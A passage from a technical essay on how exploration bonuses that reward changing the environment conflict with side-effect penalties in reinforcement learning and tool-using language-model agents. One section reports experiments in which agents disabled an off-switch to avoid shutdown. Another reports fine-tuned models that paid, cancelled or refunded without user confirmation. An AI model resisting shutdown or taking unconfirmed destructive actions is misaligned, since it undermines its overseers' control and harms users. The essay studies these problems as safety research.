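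These results depend on how the system represents the lamp. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may be constant in one representation and constantly changing in another. If the bonus and the penalty share an embedding that leaves out the lamp, neither will reflect changes to it.

### Changes that the agent can undo

Relative reachability reduces the conflict more usefully, because it measures something different from the bonus. If the room has 25 cells where the agent can stand, and the door, the vase and the lamp each have two conditions, there are 25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 possible states. With γ_r = 1, opening the door incurs no penalty, because the agent can shut it again and still reach all 200. Breaking the vase makes the 100 states with an intact vase unreachable, so the deviation is 100/200 = 0.5.

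The following rewards and penalties assume that distances add up when several things change, and leave out the agent's own movement:

| Event | Change bonus | Penalty: distance from stepwise inaction | Penalty: distance from the start | Penalty: relative reachability, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the door | ω | λ | λ at every step while it is open | 0 |
| The agent breaks the vase | ω | λ | λ at every step from then on | λ/2 |
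| The lamp switches by itself | ω | 0 | λ at every step while it differs from the start | 0 |

Only the last column treats the door and the vase differently from the moment of the change. With λ above 2ω, the agent still gains from opening the door but loses from breaking the vase. The designer can therefore keep the bonus for exploration without rewarding that kind of damage, at least before the visit count takes effect.

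When γ_r is below 1, relative reachability also gives reversible changes a small penalty, because the old states are now a few steps further away. AUP likewise gives only a light penalty to changes that the agent can easily reverse.

Reversibility is an imperfect guide to harm, since breaking eggs for an omelette is irreversible but intended, and leaving a front door open is reversible but may be a bad idea. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) describes an agent that opens the door to go shopping. With a stepwise baseline, the open door becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, so the agent has no reason to shut it. A change bonus would reward shutting the door, but would reward opening it again just as much.

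Measures of the agent's options can also miss damage that has little to do with the agent. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of vases breaking on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the calculation of what the agent can achieve.

An experiment by Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, supports the idea that a bonus and a penalty can work together if they measure different things. Their agent moved through a small grid with breakable vats, some of which held a trapped person. It had a penalty for lowering its own attainable returns on random goals. It also had a bonus for raising the returns that it would expect in the trapped person's place. In one layout, where the person was off the agent's route, these were the results:

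| Reward | Vats left whole | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 100% | 0% |
| Task and penalty | 100% | 0% |
| Task, penalty and bonus | 0.2% | 99.8% |

When an empty vat stood in its way, the agent with both terms left it intact 99.2% of the time. The penalty had not cancelled the bonus, yet the agent did not smash vats indiscriminately. However, the bonus was not an exploration bonus, and it depended on a convenient feature of the grid: the agent could also fall into a vat and be trapped, so it could learn from its own experience what being trapped was worth.

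### Penalties on ability

An influence bonus conflicts less directly with a penalty for change, because an agent can collect it without moving anything. The conflict is more direct when the penalty also measures what the agent is able to do.

Relative reachability and AUP both penalize side effects, but they treat gains in the agent's abilities differently. Suppose the agent picks up a key and can now reach several rooms sooner. The standard form of relative reachability counts only decreases, so an influence bonus can reward this gain without an opposing penalty. AUP takes the absolute value of the change, so it penalizes the agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable.

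Penalising an agent for gaining abilities can discourage it from resisting shutdown. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that will soon be shut down if it does nothing. It can't achieve any auxiliary goal once it is off, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable returns compared with inaction. A decrease-only penalty doesn't discourage this. In their test, the episode ended early unless the agent disabled an off-switch within two steps. Agents with relative reachability or a decrease-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while the agent with the absolute version left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference when they used the inaction baseline.

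An influence bonus would give the agent another reason to disable the switch, since it would stop collecting the bonus after shutdown. An absolute penalty would counteract this incentive, but a decrease-only penalty would not. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that an absolute penalty can also interfere with desirable changes.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising influence itself. They would prefer a cleaning robot to keep its water bucket away from delicate electronics, even if it would not use any water nearby. One candidate for such a penalty is empowerment, which other researchers maximise as an intrinsic reward. If a system used empowerment as both a bonus and a penalty, the two terms would again combine into (ω − λ) times the agent's empowerment.

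"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that penalizing empowerment "would not quite work", because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its effects are. If an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, that choice gives it only one bit of empowerment. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum, even though its impact may be slight. The penalty could also lead the agent to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

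In that last case, the conflict is reversed, because the empowerment penalty favours breaking the vase, while a bonus for influence over the vase favours keeping it whole and within reach. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that maximising empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible damage but also to interfere with other processes.

They also considered penalising only a loss of empowerment. But if the agent could no longer reach one state and could now reach a different one instead, its empowerment might stay the same, and it would not be penalised for whatever it had destroyed.

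Later work also found technical problems. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that it can jump when the designer changes the number of steps it covers, an arbitrary choice. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests minimising only the irreversible, or "destructive", part of empowerment, which would be closer to relative reachability than to the original proposal.

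### A broken vase makes familiar places new

RIDE's episodic count can further reward irreversible change. If the count covers the full state, breaking a vase makes every later state different from all earlier ones.

Suppose the agent has visited each of the room's 25 cells four times, with the vase whole and the door and lamp left as they were. Each step to another cell changes the embedding by 0.4. On a fifth tour of the room, each step earns 0.4/√5, or about 0.18, so the tour earns about 4.5. If the agent breaks the vase first, every cell counts as unvisited, so each step earns the full 0.4 and the tour earns 10. Breaking the vase therefore adds about 5.5 to the next tour, in addition to the bonus for the breakage. Over the next four tours, the agent would earn about 27.8 with the vase broken, compared with 15.9 with it whole.

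Opening the door would renew the count in the same way, and the agent could close it again. But once the agent has also visited the states with the door open many times, it can still reach new states by breaking the vase. If only the vase can change, an agent that maximises this bonus over a long episode does best to break it about halfway through, so that it can divide its visits evenly between states with the vase intact and states with it broken.

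For relative reachability to protect the vase, λ therefore has to be much larger than 2ω, the threshold suggested by the table above. With one more tour to come, breaking the vase earns about 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 in bonuses before weighting, so λ/2 has to exceed about 6.5ω, which means λ has to exceed about 13ω. With four more tours, λ has to exceed about 26ω. A designer who compared only the bonus and penalty for the breakage itself would set λ far too low.

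The effect depends on what the code counts. If it counts only the agent's position, breaking the vase doesn't renew any bonus. If it counts the agent's view, as in MiniGrid, breaking the vase makes only the views that include it new. Opened doors likewise made views new for Henaff and colleagues' NovelD agent. The count-based bonus that Viteri and colleagues analysed similarly favours keeping a changing display active.

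Short episodes reduce the incentive. If the agent has time to visit each cell only once, it gains nothing from making the cells new again, and breaking something earns only the ordinary change bonus.

### A test with moving obstacles

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognised that RIDE might attract an agent to large changes even when they are undesirable, so they tested it on MiniGrid's DynamicObstacles task, in which the agent starts at a random place and has to reach a fixed goal while obstacles move around the grid. Chasing the obstacles earns a large intrinsic reward, but the RIDE agent still learned to avoid them and solve the task at several levels of difficulty. The researchers conclude that RIDE can learn effectively in some tasks where high-impact actions are harmful.

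However, the task itself penalises those actions. A collision gives an extrinsic reward of −1, a penalty about as large as the reward for reaching the goal. It also ends the episode, so the agent can no longer reach the goal or collect any further bonuses. The experiment shows that a strong extrinsic penalty can outweigh the change bonus.

Side effects typically carry no such penalty. If the designer forgot to include a vase in the task reward, breaking it gives an extrinsic reward of 0 and the episode continues. An agent could learn to avoid every obstacle in DynamicObstacles and still break every vase in a room where the task reward doesn't cover them.

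Tests for side effects therefore keep the harm out of the agent's reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli subtracted 2 from an agent's score for a side effect, but the agent never received that penalty during training. DynamicObstacles has no hidden penalty of this kind, so it can't show what RIDE does when people would object to a change that the task reward doesn't penalize.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel left this problem for future work. They call for algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, both to keep the agent safe and to stop it from pursuing large changes that don't help with its task.

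## Ways to pay for some changes and not others

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand to press a block without striking it, using a penalty for force and a bonus for surprise. With the penalty alone, the hand learned to avoid all contact. Adding the bonus restored learning, but only when it rewarded surprise about the penalty itself.

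### Pressing a block gently

The hand has five fingers and a touch sensor in each fingertip. It gets a reward of 1, and the episode ends, when a fingertip presses the block with more than 5 newtons (N). The penalty depends on the impact m, which is the increase in force from one time step to the next. For one fingertip, it is

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Going from no contact to 5 N in a single step incurs a penalty of about 5.0, five times the reward for success. Building up the same force in five steps of 1 N incurs a total penalty of about 0.6, so a gentle press is still worthwhile. But an untrained hand is penalized before it completes the task. Agents with the penalty and no bonus never succeeded, although agents without the penalty learned the task quickly.

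Huang and colleagues tried two bonuses for surprise, each based on the predictions of five neural networks. One rewarded the agent when the hand's next state was unlikely according to the networks. When this bonus was combined with the penalty, the hand tried unusual positions but seldom touched anything, and the agent did not learn the task. The curiosity module ICM also failed.

The bonus that worked rewarded the agent when the size of the penalty was unlikely according to the networks. It applies only when there is a penalty, and the two add up to

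a · surprise − (1 − a) · penalty

where a is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. With the settings for the real hand, a is about 0.94 for an impact of 1 N and about 0.001 for an impact of 5 N. The bonus therefore refunds most of the penalty for a gentle touch and almost none of it for a hard one. So the two terms do partly cancel, but only where Huang and colleagues wanted them to.

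In simulation, agents with this bonus learned as fast as agents without a penalty and pressed more gently. In a harder version, an impact above 3 N broke the block and ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. Agents with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Only the combination of the penalty and surprise about the penalty worked well on both versions, in simulation and on a real hand.

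For damage that a force sensor can register, this removes the conflict between exploring and being careful. Someone still has to decide what to measure and how much force is acceptable. A finger could slide a vase off a shelf with very little force, and neither term would reflect the fall.

Language models may face a similar problem. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalizing tool use heavily early in training may teach a model to avoid tools rather than learn when they help.

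### A bonus for chosen objects only

A designer can also limit the bonus to certain objects. Suppose opening a door and breaking a vase each change the state by 1, and a penalty of weight λ covers both. If the change bonus, of weight ω, covers only the door, opening the door earns ω − λ and breaking the vase earns −λ. With ω = 0.10 and λ = 0.04, these rewards are 0.06 and −0.04. If the bonus covered both objects, both actions would earn ω − λ, so no choice of weights could reward one and penalize the other.

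Seitzer and colleagues' measure, causal action influence, already requires choosing which changes to reward. Restricting the reward in this way need not make exploration worse. In the experiments with the box-pushing robot, a novelty bonus for the box alone did much better than one for the whole state.

This moves the conflict to the choice of objects, because the designer has to know which ones are safe to move. That is easy for a simulated table with one block on it and much harder for a house. An object can also be safe to move in some ways but not others. A robot would still earn the bonus for influencing a block if it swung the block into a window. And if the task requires opening a drawer that the designer left off the list, the agent gets no bonus for opening it.

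Choosing features instead of objects is even harder when the features come from a learned embedding, because the embedding may not contain any number that corresponds to the door. The designer could instead withhold the bonus for changes the agent can't undo, but *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that prompted vision-language models barely detected irreversible states and that trained detectors did not generalise to structurally different manipulation tasks.

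### Adjusting the weight automatically

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the balance between the bonus and the task reward during training. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on the extrinsic reward alone and another, the mixed policy, on

(1 + α) · r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic

If α rises from 0 to 4, the task reward counts five times as much relative to the bonus. EIPO raises α when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other policy, and lowers it when the mixed policy earns more. This is meant to keep the mixed policy from ever giving up task reward to collect the bonus.

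Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, using RND as the bonus. Averaged over the games, an agent with a fixed-weight bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring an agent without the bonus. With EIPO, the chance was 65%. EIPO also had a 59% chance of outscoring an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. The gains were less consistent in a preliminary test with ICM. Neither RND nor ICM is a change bonus.

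EIPO addresses the conflict between the bonus and the task, but α depends only on extrinsic reward. If breaking a vase doesn't affect that reward, the breakage won't cause EIPO to raise α, and a change bonus would still reward it.

If the designer subtracts a side-effect penalty from the extrinsic reward so that EIPO enforces it too, the agent may stop exploring. Until the agent finds the goal, the policy without the bonus does best by staying still. The mixed policy loses extrinsic reward whenever it opens a door, so α rises. Opening the door then earns ω − (1 + α)λ, which becomes negative once α exceeds 1.5 if ω = 0.10 and λ = 0.04. Automatic weighting therefore can't replace a penalty that treats doors and vases differently.

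### Capping the bonus

Another approach limits the bonus relative to the reward that it accompanies. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), trained a language model on maths problems, with a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their curiosity bonus B is higher when the model had assigned a lower probability to the words it produced. In their main setting, the total reward is

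r + ω · min( |r|/3, B )

With ω = 1, the bonus can raise the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to at most −0.67, and the reward for a correct answer from 1 to at most 1.33. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore always negative, however unusual the answer is.

This bonus raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. When Dai and colleagues kept the cap but held ω constant throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. The best result came from keeping ω high early in training and then removing the bonus abruptly.

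The same cap would also keep a penalty negative when the agent has a change bonus. If breaking a vase carries a penalty of 0.6 and would earn a change bonus of 1, the totals are:

- without the cap: −0.6 + 1 = 0.4
- with the cap: −0.6 + min(0.6/3, 1) = −0.4

But where the reward is 0, the cap is also 0. In a sparse-reward maze, the agent would get no bonus at almost every step, even though sparse rewards are the reason to add a bonus. Dai and colleagues avoid this because every answer earns either 1 or −1. For a maze, the designer could apply the cap only to steps with a negative reward. Opening a door, which carries no penalty, would then earn the full 1, while breaking the vase would still lose the agent 0.4.

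This depends on a penalty that doesn't apply to opening the door, such as relative reachability. If opening the door also carried a penalty of 0.6, the agent would lose 0.4 by opening it too, and would do best to change nothing.

Even with a suitable penalty, the cap covers only the step on which the vase breaks. With RIDE's episodic count, breaking the vase also raises the bonuses on later steps, by about 5.5 over the next tour in the earlier example. A stepwise penalty is zero on those later steps, so the cap doesn't apply to them. The agent therefore has less incentive to break the vase than it would without the cap, but breaking it is still worthwhile.

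### One policy to explore and another to act

The designer can keep the bonus out of the final policy's reward. One policy explores and receives the change bonus, while the final policy learns from the same experience but receives only the extrinsic reward and any side-effect penalty. The bonus and the penalty are never added together, so they can't cancel. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mention one such method, Action Guidance, which other researchers tested in a real-time strategy game.

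Learning a task from another policy's experience can be difficult. Chen and colleagues compared EIPO with Decoupled-RND, which trains separate policies and keeps them similar but does not require the mixed policy to match the other's extrinsic reward. In games where RND improved on having no bonus, these were the mean scores relative to an agent without a bonus:

| Method | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
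|---|---|---|
| RND, fixed weight | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |
| Decoupled-RND | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The wide intervals suggest that a few games account for most of the first two averages. Decoupled-RND still lost nearly all the benefit of exploring. This may be partly because all three methods used PPO, a learning algorithm designed to train on a policy's own recent behaviour.

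The final policy can also learn unwanted behavior from the exploration data. Suppose the exploring policy always reached the goal by walking through a row of vases, because it earned a bonus for each one it broke. The data then contain no example of a careful route. The final policy may learn to walk through the vases too, even though it was never rewarded for breaking anything. If its reward doesn't cover vases, it gets no incentive to avoid them.

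Imitation makes this more likely, because the final policy learns to reproduce the actions themselves. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a partial remedy for agents that use tools. When an action fails, the model isn't trained to imitate it, but the action and the error message stay in the history so the model can learn how to recover. This helps when a mistake produces an error, but deleting the wrong file usually produces a success message.

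Policies may also share parts of a network. Chen and colleagues' two policies use the same image-processing layers, and EIPO needs extra training objectives to stop improvements in one policy from damaging the other.

So using separate policies removes the conflict from the final policy's reward, but not necessarily from its behaviour. The exploring policy still breaks vases during training.

### Exploring in a simulation

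Exploration in a simulator causes no real damage. For agents that use software tools, the simulator can be a language model. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes DeepAgent, a system that explores simulated versions of software interfaces because training on the real ones is costly and unstable. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free 8-billion-parameter model to simulate the whole environment.

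Training an agent in a simulator postpones the problem of harmful changes until the agent starts real work. If deleting a file has no consequences in the simulation, an agent that gets a bonus for making changes can learn to delete files freely and keep doing so afterwards. The simulation therefore needs a penalty for deletion, or the agent needs further training without the bonus.

A learned world model can also predict an action's effects just before the agent takes it. *R-WoM* (2025) uses one to predict several steps ahead for each action a computer-use agent is considering, because many of these actions are irreversible or hard to undo. A system could compute a change bonus from such predictions without changing any real files, but the world model could predict the effects of deletion only if its training data had covered them. The predictions may also help little when the agent has better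 information, as *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports for agents that already have tutorials.

### Teaching agents what their tools do

Descriptions of tools can supply information that a comparison of screenshots lacks. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

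- Pure tools compute something from their inputs, such as the date of next Friday.
- Read tools look something up without changing it.
- Write tools make changes that the agent can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- Destructive tools make changes that nobody can take back.

The labels depend on consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because its recipients can read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Before using a destructive tool, the agent has to propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. A program replays the agent's actions to check that it did this, without human labels or a language model as judge.

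Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small language models on examples of correct behaviour, with no exploration bonus. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 53% of the tasks in the office and took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After fine-tuning, it solved 99% and took none.

They then tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that had not appeared in training. These were the results over 547 tasks:

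| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| Trained without seeing the labels | 83% | 24 |
| Trained with the labels in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Trained without labels, then to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but more likely to pay, cancel or refund without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych say this happened because the model linked asking to the names of the office tools, so they added the labels to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names in a third of the office examples. The number of unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The most cautious version took five unconfirmed actions, but it solved fewer tasks than the untrained model.

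Labels can also control when an agent has to wait for approval. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weaker model can look things up on its own, but a stronger model must approve any action that changes the state.

A designer could use the same labels in a change bonus, rewarding write actions but not destructive ones. In the earlier example, where opening a menu and deleting a file each earned 0.05, opening the menu would still earn 0.05 and deleting the file would earn nothing. Kovalenko and Redchych did not test such a bonus. Whoever labels the tools would have to resolve the conflict instead, and the bonus would be hard to use with agents such as ScreenExplorer's, which click on screen coordinates, because the same kind of click can open a menu or confirm a deletion.

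*StateForge* (2026) goes further and specifies the wanted changes for each task. Its state-change reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives the agent credit for each target change and deducts for unintended ones. The agent earns the full 1 only if the final state differs from the starting state in exactly the specified ways. This reward makes up 90% of the total, and the rest depends on correct formatting.

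This removes the conflict within the part of the state that the system compares, because breaking something that isn't on the list can only lower the reward. But someone or something has to produce the list for every task. The result is a detailed extrinsic reward rather than an exploration bonus, so it can't direct an agent towards useful changes that the list leaves out.
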